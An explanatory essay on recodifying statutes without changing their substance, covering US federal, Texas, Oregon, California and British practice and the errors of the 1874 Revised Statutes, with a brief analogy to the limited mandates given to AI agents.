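# What recodifying statutes without changing them teaches about giving AI agents limited authority

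## What it means to recodify a law without changing it

To recodify statutes is to rearrange and reword them into a new code without changing their substance. Congress first ordered such a revision in 1866, and legislatures in the United States now leave most of the work to small staffs of lawyers. These lawyers may replace nearly every word of a statute, merge sections and renumber the whole, but everyone should have exactly the same rights and duties under the new text as under the old.

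The question also comes up when people ask an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, without approval of each one) to reorganise a company's internal rules or rewrite old software, on the understanding that everything will work as it did before. Legislatures and courts have long experience with this kind of instruction, including cases where it went wrong.

### Why statutes need rearranging

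A legislature passes laws one at a time and publishes them in order of date. A statute published this way is called a session law. Congress's session laws go into a series called the Statutes at Large. According to Sullivan's *A Textualist Response to Two Texts* (2025), the series became awkward to use once the Civil War and Reconstruction had greatly increased the number of statutes. Texas numbers its session laws in the order in which the secretary of state receives them, so a law's number is unrelated to its subject. One act of 1995, for example, is Chapter 981 of its session.

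The Statutes at Large print laws in order of date, which makes it hard to find the current law on a subject. A later act often changes only a few words of an earlier one and leaves the rest alone. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *The United States Code* gives the example of section 1886 of the Social Security Act, which Congress has amended more than 40 times since 1982. Someone with only the Statutes at Large would have to find all those amendments and apply them in turn. A code arranges statutes by subject and includes the amendments, so readers don't have to do this themselves. The federal code filled one volume in 1926 and now fills more than 40.

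Codes, too, become hard to use over time, and eventually someone has to rearrange them and usually reword them. Texas revised its statutes in 1925 by putting the subjects in alphabetical order and numbering the articles consecutively. That left no room for new law, so the publisher added letters to the article numbers until the system became confusing, according to the Texas Legislative Council's *Reading Statutes and Bills*. The federal code has section numbers like 42 U.S.C. 300ff-111 for much the same reason. It also mixes drafting habits from more than a century and still contains provisions that expired long ago.

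A reviser is the person or office that prepares a recodification. In Texas, the reviser is the Texas Legislative Council, which the legislature directed in 1963 to carry out a continuing revision of the 1925 statutes. Most Texas law is now in 27 topical codes. According to the Council's *Code Projects*, each draft chapter presents the revised law (the proposed new text) and then the source law (the text it replaces), followed by a "revisor's note" where a change or omission needs explaining.

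The legislature must still pass the result. Plural's *HB 1620* (2025) records one such act, which became law on 28 May 2025 without the governor's signature. Legislators also keep amending the old statutes while the revisers are replacing them. A revision bill before the Texas Legislature (2025) dealt with this by carrying any amendment from the same session into the new code provision, even though the bill repealed the amended statute.

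The federal reviser is the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which the House of Representatives set up in 1974. The Speaker of the House appoints its head, and Sullivan puts its staff at about thirteen, all of them attorneys. Some of them classify, which means deciding where in the code each new law belongs. Others codify, which means restating a whole subject as a single bill and sending it to the House Judiciary Committee. The office prefers to codify subjects it calls "quiet". By law, a restatement must conform to the "understood policy, intent, and purpose" of the Congress that passed the original laws.

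### Evidence of the law and the law itself

A reviser's mistake matters more or less depending on the legal standing of the code that contains it. Federal law recognises two kinds of standing, and the difference comes from one sentence, 1 U.S.C. 204(a).

An unenacted title of the U.S. Code is an editors' compilation of statutes. Congress passed the statutes but never the compilation. Such a title serves to "establish prima facie the laws of the United States", which means that courts presume its text is correct until someone shows that the underlying statute reads differently, and then they follow the statute. The Supreme Court wrote in *Stephan v. United States* (1943) that "the Code cannot prevail over the Statutes at Large when the two are ..."

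Editors left section 92, a banking provision, out of the 1952 code, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918. Federal agencies continued to rely on it. In 1986, according to Quimbee's *National Bank of Oregon v. Insurance Agents*, a bank asked to sell insurance through its branch in Banks, Oregon, a town of 489 people. The regulator approved the request under section 92, and a trade association of insurance agents challenged the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993) that Congress had never repealed the section. It was still law because it remained in the Statutes at Large, even though the editors had omitted it from the code.

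With an enacted code, by contrast, the legislature passes the code as a statute and usually repeals the source law in the same act. A federal title enacted this way is called a "positive law" title, and its text is "legal evidence of the laws therein contained". The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Positive Law Codification* explains that nobody needs the Statutes at Large to prove the wording unless they suspect a printing error.

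In 1874, Congress tried to enact all federal law at once and repealed the original statutes. The result was full of errors, and Congress grew wary of repealing original statutes. The House passed a new code in the 1920s that would have repealed them again, but the Senate objected. In 1926 the two chambers compromised on a code that repealed nothing and was only prima facie evidence of the law. Roy Fitzgerald, who chaired the House committee in charge, urged users to look for mistakes: "Scrutinize it. Test it. It is only presumed to be the law." He hoped Congress would enact the code outright once time had shown it to be correct.

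Since 1947 Congress has enacted the United States Code title by title. According to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's January 2026 slides, *Positive Law Codification*, 27 of the 54 titles have been enacted. Sullivan describes nearly half of federal statutory law as enacted this way, which is about right as a count of titles, but the office estimates that those 27 titles hold only about 25 percent of the code by volume.

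A reviser's error matters more once Congress enacts the title. If an unenacted title contains an error, the original text is still in force and anyone can produce it, as the Oregon bank did. With an enacted title, Congress has voted for the wrong words and has usually repealed the right ones. Yet each time, Congress also declares that it intends the new title to conform to the original enactments. Sullivan points out that courts must then obey two commands, to treat the enacted text as the law and to read it as meaning what the old text meant. These commands conflict only where the reviser has made a substantive change, meaning a change of wording or arrangement that alters what the law requires, permits or provides in at least one case.

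### One provision, from 1958 to 2010

The law that created the US space agency went through every stage of this process. President Eisenhower signed it on 29 July 1958. Section 102(b), reproduced in NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), put space activities under a civilian agency, except those tied to weapons and defence, which went to the Department of Defense. The President was to decide which of the two was in charge of a given activity, "in conformity with section 201 (e)". Section 201 created a National Aeronautics and Space Council to advise the President, and subsection (e) listed duties of the President, including settling disagreements between agencies.

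Editors then placed the act in Title 42 of the code, "The Public Health and Welfare", which Congress has never enacted as a title. Section 102 became section 2451 and section 201 became section 2471, so the editors changed the cross-reference between them to match.

In 1973 a reorganisation plan abolished the Council, and section 2471 was dropped from the code after the 1970 edition. The text in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2451* includes a subsection on asteroids that Congress added in 2005, but it still refers to section 2471(e), which by then had been gone for more than thirty years. Unenacted titles accumulate outdated references like this because their editors make only technical adjustments to Congress's words.

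By the 2000s, the space laws were scattered across Titles 15, 42 and 49 of the U.S. Code. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel drafted a bill to gather them into a new Title 51, posted a draft online and asked for comments. Two versions lapsed in earlier Congresses before a third reached the House Judiciary Committee in 2009. The committee approved it by voice vote without holding hearings.

A table in the House Judiciary Committee's report, *To Enact Certain Laws Relating to National and Commercial Space Programs* (2009), shows what happened to every old section. The bill repeals some as obsolete, such as a requirement for a satellite data plan by July 1994. It renumbers others, including section 2451, which became 51 U.S.C. 20102. The report's notes explain changes in wording. For subsection (b), the office wrote that it had dropped "in conformity with section 201(e)" because the Council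 no longer existed.

That reasoning depends on the law as amended. The note describes section 201(e) as a list of the Council's functions, but the 1958 version listed the President's duties. A reviser who read only the original statute might have hesitated to cut the reference to that section.

The House took up U.S. Congress' *Enactment of Title 51* (2010) on 13 January 2010, and it became law on 18 December. It has six sections. Section 2 states the intent to conform to the original enactments, section 3 contains the entire new title, and section 6 repeals the old provisions. Between those dates, the last part of subsection (b) changed as follows.

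| Stage | Citation | Which agency the President determines | Closing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session law, 1958 | Section 102(b) | "which such agency" | "by the President in conformity with section 201 (e)" |
| Unenacted code | 42 U.S.C. 2451(b) | "which such agency" | "by the President in conformity with section 2471 (e) of this title" |
| Enacted code, 2010 | 51 U.S.C. 20102(b) | "which agency" | "by the President" |

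The third column shows a change from "which such agency" to "which agency". The old wording meant one of the two agencies just named, but the new wording, read alone, would let the President pick a third. The missing word very probably alters nothing, because the rest of the sentence still divides all space activities between the civilian agency and the Department of Defense. Neither the committee's report nor the notes in the United States Code's *Title 51* (2011) cover this change, or the change from "mankind" to "humankind" in subsection (a), which dedicates space activities to the benefit of all humankind. The office writes notes for revisions that it thinks need explaining, and it evidently thought that these did not.

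Title 51 immediately began to go out of date because Congress kept passing space laws. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 117-192*, some of these were again placed in Title 42 and others in notes to Title 51. The office then had to draft another bill to move them into the title itself.

### Principals and mandates

Two more terms apply to both revisers and AI agents. A principal is the person or body that gives a delegate its task and in whose name the delegate acts. A mandate is the statement of what the delegate may do, may not do and must report. Congress is the principal of the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, and the core of the office's mandate is one sentence of statute, 2 U.S.C. 285b(1). An AI agent's principal may be a company or an individual, and the agent's mandate may be a few lines of written instructions plus whatever its tools allow it to do.

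The cases are comparable because each delegate is told to change the form of something while keeping its effects, and has to work out which words or settings produce those effects. An agent that tidies a company's expense rules has to decide whether an odd exception is a leftover or something people depend on, much as the office had to decide whether a reference to a defunct Council still had any effect. A wrong decision may harm someone who never saw the mandate, such as an employee whose claim is refused under the new rules or a small-town bank that can no longer find its right to sell insurance.

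## What revisers may and may not change

Revisers commonly describe their work as non-substantive, but their mandates set different limits. Some require the law's effect to stay the same but let the reviser rewrite every sentence. Others restrict which edits the reviser may make, or allow small changes to the law if legislators approve them.

### The mandates side by side

Under section 323.007 of the *Texas Government Code*, as reproduced by FindLaw, the Texas Legislative Council "may not alter the sense, meaning, or effect of the statute" it is revising. It can still change the wording a great deal. According to its *Drafting Manual* (2025), revision involves "complete redrafting of the statutory language". The attorney in charge of a chapter reads the statutes and the case law on them, drops whatever is invalid, duplicative or ineffective, and rewrites the rest as a single statute.

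The prohibition has a constitutional basis. The Texas constitution normally confines a bill to one subject and requires it to set out in full the text it amends. The Texas House Judiciary & Civil Jurisprudence Committee's *Bill Analysis* of a 2025 bill that amended twenty codes explains that revisions are exempt from both rules. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of the companion bill adds that the constitution limits such a bill to changes that don't alter the law's meaning. A new policy hidden in one of these bills would escape the rules that help legislators notice what they are voting on.

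The federal mandate is looser. 2 U.S.C. 285b, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Office of Law Revision Counsel* (2023), ties a restatement to Congress's original policy, intent and purpose, but the same sentence also calls for corrections that "remove ambiguities, contradictions, and other imperfections both of substance and of form". It adds "separately stated", which most naturally means that the office must set these corrections apart so that Congress can see them.

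Conforming to a policy is also different from preserving an effect. If Congress worded a sentence so badly that it defeated the law's purpose, a Texas-style reviser would have to reproduce the bad result, while the federal Office of the Law Revision Counsel could argue for fixing it. The office writes that the meaning and effect of the laws remain unchanged, but also that codification clarifies ambiguous provisions and resolves inconsistent ones, after the office consults agencies, committees and outside experts. Both descriptions can be true only if removing an ambiguity doesn't count as changing the law.

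Oregon's legislature restricts the edits as well as the result. According to Public.Law's *Powers and duties of Legislative Counsel in preparing editions for publication*, the state's Legislative Counsel may not alter the "sense, meaning, effect or substance" of any act, and within that limit may do only seven things:

1. renumber sections and parts of sections
2. rearrange sections
3. change reference numbers to match the new numbering
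4. delete references to repealed sections
5. substitute the proper section, chapter or other division numbers
6. make capitalisation and spelling uniform
7. correct "manifest" clerical, grammatical or typographical errors

The list doesn't include rewriting a clumsy sentence, even if the meaning would stay the same. Similarly, the Revised Code of Washington's *Codification and revision of laws* lets the reviser edit statutes "in the following respects only" and without changing their meaning. The code's *Duty of code reviser in arranging laws*, a rule that dates from 1890, requires the reviser to bracket any words he or she inserts when arranging laws for publication.

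These lists govern a smaller job than the Texas one, since the editors are preparing laws for publication rather than drafting a new code for the legislature to pass. The lists are easy to enforce because anyone can compare two texts and see whether an edit is of a listed kind, while deciding whether the meaning has changed takes someone who knows the subject. The general ban on changing meaning is still necessary, because a listed edit can change the meaning too. For example, Oregon's list lets editors rearrange sections, and a section can mean something different in a new place.

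In 2006 California's legislature wrote a mandate for a single project, simplifying the state's statutes on deadly weapons. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2010) traces the project to 2004, when Governor Schwarzenegger vetoed a firearms bill on the ground that the state should first reorganise its gun laws so that people could understand them. The legislature gave the job to the California Law Revision Commission, a state agency that studies the law and recommends legislation, and told it to "[n]either expand nor contract the scope of criminal liability". Read literally, this rules out changes to criminal liability but not to other legal effects, such as civil liability.

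The act that came out of the project contains a no-change clause, a statement in the enacting law that the legislature does not intend the revision to alter the law's substance. The clause, quoted in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 16005* (2023), declares the act "entirely nonsubstantive in effect" and requires readers to interpret every provision that way, down to each cross-reference. It goes further than the 2006 mandate, which bound the Commission during drafting, because it is addressed to anyone who reads the finished act, including judges.

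The California Law Revision Commission now works under two different limits. Its *Topics Authorized for Study* reproduces a 2024 resolution under which its revision of the law on toxic substances "shall not make any substantive changes". For the Fish and Game Code, the resolution rules out only a "significant substantive change". The word "significant" is probably deliberate, since both phrases appear in the same document.

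Tidying the law tends to change it a little, and the British procedure provides for this most openly. Under the *Consolidation of Enactments (Procedure) Act 1949*, the Lord Chancellor may propose "corrections and minor improvements" to go with a bill that consolidates existing statutes. These include resolving ambiguities, removing doubts, bringing obsolete provisions into line with modern practice and removing unimportant anomalies. Before presenting a memorandum of the proposals to Parliament, the Lord Chancellor must publish a notice of where to get a copy and how to comment. A joint committee of both Houses waits at least a month before considering the proposals.

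The committee may then approve the proposals, with or without alterations, if the Speakers of both Houses agree. Neither the committee nor the Speakers may approve a change so important that Parliament ought to enact it separately. For the rest of the bill's passage, Parliament treats the approved corrections as though they were already law, so the bill can go forward as a plain restatement.

The mandates differ most on how to handle ambiguous text and text that seems obsolete, both of which revisers come across constantly.

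| Mandate | Ambiguity in the old text | Provision that looks obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The reviser preserves it | The reviser drops it if it no longer has any effect, and explains why in a note |
| Oregon | No listed edit covers it | No listed edit covers it, apart from deleting references to repealed sections |
| California, deadly weapons | The Commission left it in place and listed it for the legislature | The same |
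| United States, federal | The office clarifies it after consultation | The office leaves it out or proposes its repeal, with an explanation |
| United Kingdom, 1949 Act | The Lord Chancellor may propose resolving it, and the joint committee and Speakers must approve | The same |

### A test for "no change"

A simple test makes these differences easier to see. It is only an expository device, and courts do not apply it in this form. Take any set of facts, *f*. Let Old(*f*) be the set of outcomes that a court could reasonably reach on those facts under the old text, and New(*f*) the set it could reasonably reach under the new text. The revision changes nothing of substance if

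Old(*f*) = New(*f*) for every *f*.

On most facts the law is clear, so each set contains one outcome. But suppose a statute exempts "charitable schools and hospitals" from a tax, and no court has decided whether a hospital run for profit is exempt. A court could reasonably apply "charitable" to both nouns or only to the first, so Old contains two outcomes, exempt and taxable. A reviser who writes "charitable schools and charitable hospitals" makes the sentence clearer, but New then contains only "taxable", and the hospital loses its arguable case for exemption.

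Resolving an ambiguity is therefore a substantive change, even when the reviser picks the reading that most judges would have picked. If no reasonable court would have adopted the other reading, the old text was badly written but not ambiguous in the relevant sense, so clarifying it is not a substantive change.

The Texas Legislative Council follows this logic. If its staff cannot resolve an ambiguity "without a potential substantive effect, the ambiguity is preserved". In the example, a Texas reviser could modernise everything around "charitable schools and hospitals" but would have to carry that phrase into the new code unchanged. This can look like bad drafting to someone who doesn't know the reason.

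The Council also declines to write a court decision into a code unless the state's court of last resort has approved it. This seems to follow from the test, since once the highest court has settled a question, only one outcome remains possible and the reviser can safely spell it out. After a lower court's ruling, both outcomes remain possible because the highest court may still decide the other way. California's deadly weapons act avoided the issue with a provision, found in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, that the act does not reflect "any assessment of any judicial decision" on the laws it restates. This makes it hard to argue that the legislature endorsed a court's reading by re-enacting the words.

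By this test, the federal and British mandates authorise small substantive changes. The 1949 Act implies this by banning only changes above a certain importance. The federal office's statement that meaning and effect remain unchanged is harder to defend where the original statute was truly ambiguous.

### The missing "immediately"

A revision can also allow an outcome that the old text ruled out. The Texas Supreme Court dealt with an example in its 1998 opinion *Tonia Jones, Petitioner, v. Lisa Fowler, Respondent*, reproduced by FindLaw. Jones and Fowler were a couple when Jones had a child in 1992, using a sperm donor. They raised the child together until they separated in June 1994. Jones let Fowler see the child for another year, then stopped. Fowler sued for visiting rights in October 1995.

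Fowler could sue only if the Family Code gave her standing, the right to bring this kind of case. Until 1995 it gave standing to, among others, anyone who had had possession and control of the child for at least six months "immediately preceding the ...". The legislature recodified this part of the law that year, and the new version required "not less than six months preceding the filing of the petition". Fowler had lived with the child for far longer than six months, but had stopped doing so about sixteen months before she sued. The old wording ruled her out, but with "immediately" gone she could argue that she had standing.

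The trial court ruled against her. The court of appeals reversed, presuming that a legislature means to change the law when it rewrites a statute, unless it indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court then reversed the court of appeals. It first consulted dictionaries, but one defined "preceding" as coming before in time and another as coming immediately before, so it turned to the history of the legislation.

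The House's analysis of the recodification bill called it nonsubstantive. A second bill in the same session made the intended substantive changes, and the provision Fowler relied on was not among the 128 listed as amended. The Family Code had no reviser's notes, but the Supreme Court found some in the Texas Labor Code, where revisers had also cut "immediately" and explained that "'preceding' means 'immediately preceding.'" The Family Code's definition of a child's "home state" had lost the word too, and the court of appeals had kept reading that definition as before. The Supreme Court concluded that the legislature had intended no change and that Fowler had no standing.

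The old text allowed one outcome on Fowler's facts. The new text, read on its own, allowed two, and two courts reached opposite results. So the deletion fails the test if only the words count. The Supreme Court restored a single outcome only by using committee documents and notes to a different code. If every court did that, dropping the word would be harmless, but not every court does. Even in this case, it took until May 1998 to establish the effect of the supposedly unnecessary word.

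The revisers had also added the word "care" to "possession and control". Read strictly, the new wording requires more of a claimant than the old law did. The Supreme Court mentioned the addition but did not need to decide whether it mattered. Its opinion also seems to reword the new provision by accident. It quotes the provision as "care, custody, and possession", where the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1997) had quoted "care, control, and possession". The Supreme Court's own list of the changes makes sense only if the word was "control".

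The old phrase wasn't perfectly precise either. The Supreme Court warned against applying the provision mechanically, citing an earlier case in which a man kept his standing although his wife had left with the child three weeks before he filed. With a gap of two months, a court might have ruled either way. The Texas Legislature has since replaced the wording, and the six months must now end "not more than 90 days preceding" the filing. Setting a number settles most of the uncertainty, but a Texas reviser cannot make that kind of change.

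### Moved, renamed and obsolete provisions

Changing the name of a division of the code is often clerical work. The Lynnwood Municipal Code, which applies a version of Washington's list to a city's ordinances, allows the clerk to replace "this ordinance" with "chapter" or "title". The change is needed because it is no longer clear what "this ordinance" refers to once its sections are placed among others in a code.

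Suppose an old title makes it a crime to violate "this title", and a reviser splits the title into four chapters. If the penalty section now refers to "this chapter", violations of the other three chapters no longer carry that penalty. If the whole title had instead become a single chapter, the same substitution would change nothing. The reviser can't tell from the sentence alone whether the substitution changes the law, and has to check what "this title" covered and what "this chapter" covers now.

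Moving a section raises the same problem even when its words don't change. Many definitions apply only within a particular chapter or section, so a section that moves may lose a definition or gain one. The California Law Revision Commission's *Nonsubstantive Reorganization of Deadly Weapon Statutes* (2008) includes the staff's running list of such problems. The first is whether to extend fifteen definitions, including those of "assault weapon", "shotgun" and "silencer", to the entire new part of the Penal Code. The second is whether the law needs several definitions of "antique firearm". A single definition would be tidier, but it could turn some lawful conduct into a crime or the reverse, so the Commission put the question off.

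Moving a provision can also have delayed effects. Section 16585 of the Penal Code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, identifies a group of provisions by the ranges of their new section numbers, but excludes any provision that the legislature first placed within those ranges after the recodification. Without the exclusion, rules written for the old provisions could apply to a future section merely because of its number.

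A reviser can drop an obsolete provision without changing the law only if it can no longer apply to any facts. A deadline that passed decades ago, like the 1994 one for a satellite data plan in the old space laws, usually meets this test, but disuse alone is not enough. California's list includes rules for recording gun sales by methods no longer in use and two possibly obsolete exceptions to general rules. The Commission left these in place. An exception that seems obsolete may still protect a few people, and removing it from a criminal statute could make them offenders.

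Federal law requires the Office of the Law Revision Counsel to recommend that Congress repeal "obsolete, superfluous, and superseded provisions", a duty separate from restating titles, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office. Congress then decides whether to repeal them. The editors who left the small-town banks' insurance provision out of the 1952 code had instead wrongly decided for themselves that it was no longer in force.

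### Writing the problem down and leaving it alone

The National Rifle Association and the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, both sent representatives to the Commission's meetings on California's project. Even so, there was little controversy, according to the California Senate Rules Committee, because the Commission "was scrupulous about avoiding any risk of a substantive change". Whenever the Commission found a defect that it couldn't fix safely, it kept the old wording and added the defect to the list.

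By December 2008 the list had 61 entries, with nine more proposed. Some were real ambiguities, such as which of several definitions of "imitation firearm" applied to a given section. Others look like obvious slips. One statute referred to people prohibited from "processing, owning, purchasing, or receiving a firearm", where "processing" should surely be "possessing". Oregon's counsel could correct that as a manifest error, but the California staff proposed adding it to the list.

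They did the same with the words "in Sacramento" in a rule about sending gun-sale records to the state's Department of Justice. The legislature had already voted to delete those words, but another bill amending the same section had superseded the deletion. A reviser would seldom have better evidence of what the legislature wanted, but the staff still left the decision to the legislature.

The California Law Revision Commission's staff advised that, without new authority, the Commission could study only the most minor entries on the list. They recommended asking for that authority, partly because the Commission now knew the problems and was neutral on gun control. The legislature granted it in the same 2010 act that reorganised the statutes. The Commission then proposed a first batch of corrections in 2013 and a second in *Deadly Weapons* (2015).

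One correction concerned college and school police who seize a weapon at the scene of domestic violence. Read literally, the law required them to hand over a firearm within 24 hours, but not another deadly weapon such as a knife. In its 2008 list, the Commission only asked whether this was an oversight. In 2015 it reported no evidence that anyone had intended the difference, proposed adding the words "or other deadly weapon", and called the addition "a nonsubstantive change".

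That label is doubtful under the outcome test. Before the amendment, an officer who kept a seized knife for two days could have argued that he had broken no rule, and the amendment removed that argument. The label probably did little harm, since the Commission by then had authority to propose changes and printed this one with an explanation. But the edit had earlier been too risky for a nonsubstantive project, and it was labeled "nonsubstantive" only after the Commission had permission to make it.

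The same report openly proposed a larger change. The 2008 list had only questioned the awkward phrase "person, parent, or guardian" in a rule on liability for a minor's use of tear gas. The 2015 proposal reworded the phrase and also extended the liability, which had covered only those who signed a consent form, to adults who accompany a minor to get the tear gas. People who go back to fix a sentence often see something else to improve. In a recodification, extending the liability would have been outside the mandate.

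Referring problems back to the legislature is slow. In 1999 the legislature replaced "family violence" with "domestic violence" throughout one section but missed one instance. The Commission had noted the error by 2008 but didn't propose the correction until December 2015, when other entries on the list were still waiting. The legislature evidently thinks the practice is worth the delay, because the current mandate on toxic substances requires the Commission to list in its report the substantive issues it comes across.

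### Whether any rewording is neutral

A sceptic could reply that redrafting a statute without changing the law is impossible, however careful the reviser is. Lawyers look for meaning in differences of wording. The California Law Revision Commission refers to the assumption that "different terms must have been intended to have different meanings", which is why it wanted to replace a lone "examination" in provisions that used "test" the other 17 times. If one stray synonym can start an argument, redrafting a whole code creates thousands of opportunities for one. A reviser also can't check the new wording against every set of facts, because there is no end to them.

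Under the outcome test, one case with facts like Fowler's can show that a revision has failed, but no amount of checking can prove that a revision has succeeded. "No substantive change" is therefore better understood as a standard for the reviser's conduct than as a guarantee about the revised statute.

The standard still forbids many edits. It concerns the outcomes of cases rather than shades of meaning. Replacing "examination" with "test" very probably changes no outcomes, but choosing a meaning for "charitable schools and hospitals" plainly changes some. The risk also depends on the type of edit. Renumbering sections and updating the references is much safer than redrafting the sections, so Oregon and Washington get more certainty from their lists but have clumsier statutes, while Texas accepts more risk for readable ones.

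Texas also has a way to correct mistakes in its revisions. Between sessions, the Council prepares a general update bill, and one of its stated purposes is to make "necessary corrections to enacted codes to conform the codes to the source law". The Texas House Judiciary & Civil Jurisprudence Committee classes the whole bill as nonsubstantive. For these corrections, that label is accurate only if the old meaning survived the faulty revision. If the mistaken words became law when the legislature enacted them, restoring the old ones changes the law a second time.

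## How revisions are checked, and how the check failed in 1874

In June 1866 Congress authorised the President to appoint three lawyers to "revise, simplify, arrange, and consolidate" all federal statutes of general and lasting effect. Each was to receive $5,000 a year for three years, according to the House Committee on Revision of the Laws' *Creating a Commission to Codify, Revise, Double Index, and Annotate* (1919), and in 1870 Congress gave the project three more years. Sullivan reads the mandate as ruling out changes of substance, but its wording is less strict than that, because simplifying a statute means rewording it.

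The commissioners delivered their draft in 1872 or 1873 (accounts differ). According to Winston's *The Revised Statutes of the United States* (2015), the House committee in charge decided that the commissioners had changed the statutes so much that Congress would not accept the draft. In March 1873 Congress set up a joint committee to dismiss the commissioners and find one person to finish the work. The joint committee hired Thomas Jefferson Durant, a Washington lawyer, and asked him to remove the substantive changes.

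Durant spent about nine months on this. He had to compare the draft with seventeen volumes of laws and judge whether each difference mattered. He had some help, because the bill also went to "many distinguished lawyers throughout the United States" before it reached the House. Congress passed it in June 1874 as the Revised Statutes of the United States. According to a 1926 speech by Roy Fitzgerald, the Senate spent forty minutes on it. Fitzgerald, the chairman who asked users of the new federal code to search it for mistakes, had a reason to make the earlier effort look careless.

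Section 5596 of the new code repealed its source acts, covering every act passed before 1 December 1873 "any portion of which is embraced in any section of said revision". Suppose an old act had ten general provisions and Durant carried over nine. Read literally, section 5596 repealed the tenth too, because the revision included part of the same act. A provision accidentally left out of an unenacted code stays in force, but one left out of the 1874 code could be repealed.

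### What the corrections put right

Sixty-nine errors were found while the book was still being printed, and another 183 within a few years. Sullivan takes both figures from a 1938 article by Ralph Dwan and Ernest Feidler. Congress made the first corrections in *An Act to Correct Errors and Supply Omissions in the Revised Statutes*, which became law on 18 February 1875. The act amends 65 sections or groups of sections so that the revision will "truly express" the old laws. It also directs the Secretary of State to bind the corrections into the volume if practicable, and the first edition included an appendix of its errors. Congress passed a second, longer correcting act on 27 February 1877.

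Many of the corrections were trivial. The 1875 act changed "persecuting" to "prosecuting" and "crease" to "increase", and it inserted a comma in section 5452. Other corrections affected what people could do or claim.

| Section | Text of 1874 | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1842 | Allowed a territory's legislature to make a bill law without the governor's approval | 1875: does not apply in Utah and Arizona |
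| 2146 | Lacked an exception for crimes by one Indian against another | 1875: exception restored |
| 2169 | Left "free white persons" out of a section on who could be naturalised | 1875: words restored |
| 4289 | Referred to "this title" | 1875: "the seven preceding sections" |
| 1289 and 1290 | Applied to people "honorably" discharged from the service | 1877: applies to people discharged "except by way of punishment for an offense" |
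| 2450 and 2451 | Named the Secretary of the Treasury | 1877: the Secretary of the Interior |

Careful writers make the kind of mistake found in the discharge sections. "Honorably discharged" is shorter than "discharged, except by way of punishment for an offense", and most people would take them to mean the same thing. But the Army might discharge someone without honour but not as punishment for an offence. That person had a claim only under the longer wording, so the paraphrase was a substantive change under the outcome test.

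The naturalisation section is uncomfortable for a different reason. Congress restored a racial restriction because the revision was meant to reproduce the old law, which contained it. A faithful revision keeps bad rules as well as good ones. Removing the bad ones takes an ordinary bill and a debate about whether they should go.

Both correcting acts order the removal of the word "corporal" from the third line of the thirty-eighth article of war, which suggests that whoever drafted the second had not checked it against the first.

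The 1877 act is full of Army provisions, probably because War Department officials had reported errors in the code to Congress. Winston records that in December 1875 the Secretary of War, William Belknap, sent Congress a set of reports in which his bureau heads listed numerous corrections to the parts of the code that concerned them. These officials used the provisions every day and knew what they were supposed to provide. Subjects without such attentive readers may have had just as many errors but fewer corrections.

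The total of 252 is a minimum because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that Congress never repaired, such as the loss of a clause from the civil rights statute of 1871. The sections were numbered in one sequence to about 5,600, so there was roughly one known error for every 22 sections. Each error counts equally in that figure, whether it dropped a comma or a right.

### What Congress did differently

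Congress ordered a second edition in 1877 but this time did not enact it, so the 1878 edition was only prima facie evidence of the law. The commissioner who prepared it had no power to reword anything and could correct an error only where Congress had already passed an amendment. He printed the repealed words in bracketed italics and the new words in brackets beside them, so readers could see each change. The first edition remained the law on the matters it covered, including any errors Congress had not yet found.

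The next large attempt went wrong in another way. A commission that Congress created in 1897 to revise the criminal laws gradually took on the revision of all federal statutes. Its members could make any changes they saw fit if they stated their reasons briefly and clearly in a report. They worked for nine and a half years. The House Committee on Revision of the Laws later wrote that their work was "universally commended", but that Congress refused to adopt it because the changes were "too numerous and too risky".

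This commission explained its changes, as Congress required, but Congress did not enact the whole revision because there were more changes than it was willing to review. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Codification of Federal Statutes on the Judiciary*, Congress enacted parts of the work separately, as a criminal code in 1909 and a judicial code in 1911, and gave up on the rest.

In 1919 the House committee blamed Congress for giving revisers "almost unlimited powers", and proposed a new commission with much narrower ones. The commission could drop redundant and obsolete provisions, and alter the law only where necessary to match Supreme Court decisions. It would send its drafts to Congress subject by subject as it finished them. Congress would also print 5,000 copies of a report analysing the work done on each section, for courts and lawyers to use.

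The committee asked officials and judges what they thought of this plan. Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York, would have given the revisers more freedom to improve the law. He assumed that Congress would never agree, because of the fear that important changes "might escape scrutiny in Congress", a fear he wrote that he did not share. The Department of Labor, by contrast, preferred no revision at all to one that was less than "absolutely correct".

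The House passed complete codes over the next few years, but the Senate blocked them because senators believed they contained too many errors. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the experience of 1874 eventually led Congress to enact the code one title at a time.

Revising one title at a time limits how much can go wrong, but a revision can still change the law. The 1948 revision of Title 28, on the courts, did so in several places. For example, it counted the District of Columbia and the territories as states under the rule that lets federal courts hear certain lawsuits between citizens of different states. A title is small enough for Congress to debate such a change if somebody points it out.

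### The record that goes with a revision

Revisers now record their work so that other people can check it. In Texas this record is the draft chapter, with the source law printed beneath the revised law. The Texas Legislative Council says that everything of substance in the source law should reappear in the revised law, or a revisor's note should explain why it does not. Where the reorganisation has changed a cross-reference, the draft gives the current one in brackets. The Council also suggests that reviewers look up the source law in the existing statute book, because a quoted extract doesn't show the surrounding text.

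With this layout a reader can check a new section against its source in a few minutes. It is less useful to someone who starts from the old law and wants to know where a particular provision has gone. Federal revisions have a disposition table for that. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel lists every old section in the left-hand column, in its old order, and its fate in the right-hand column. The usual fates are:

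- restated
- repealed as obsolete
- repealed as unnecessary
- omitted but not repealed
- previously repealed

"Omitted but not repealed" means that the provision is left out of the new title but remains law. The 1874 revision had no such category to protect general laws that the reviser missed, since section 5596 repealed the whole act.

A second table goes the other way, listing the sections of the new title in order with the source of each. A revision note underneath, the federal equivalent of the Texas revisor's note, explains changes in wording and cites any laws they depend on. The tables and notes form one explanatory document that accompanies the bill. When the committee approves the bill, this document becomes the committee's report, and most of it later appears in the published code, where judges sometimes consult it.

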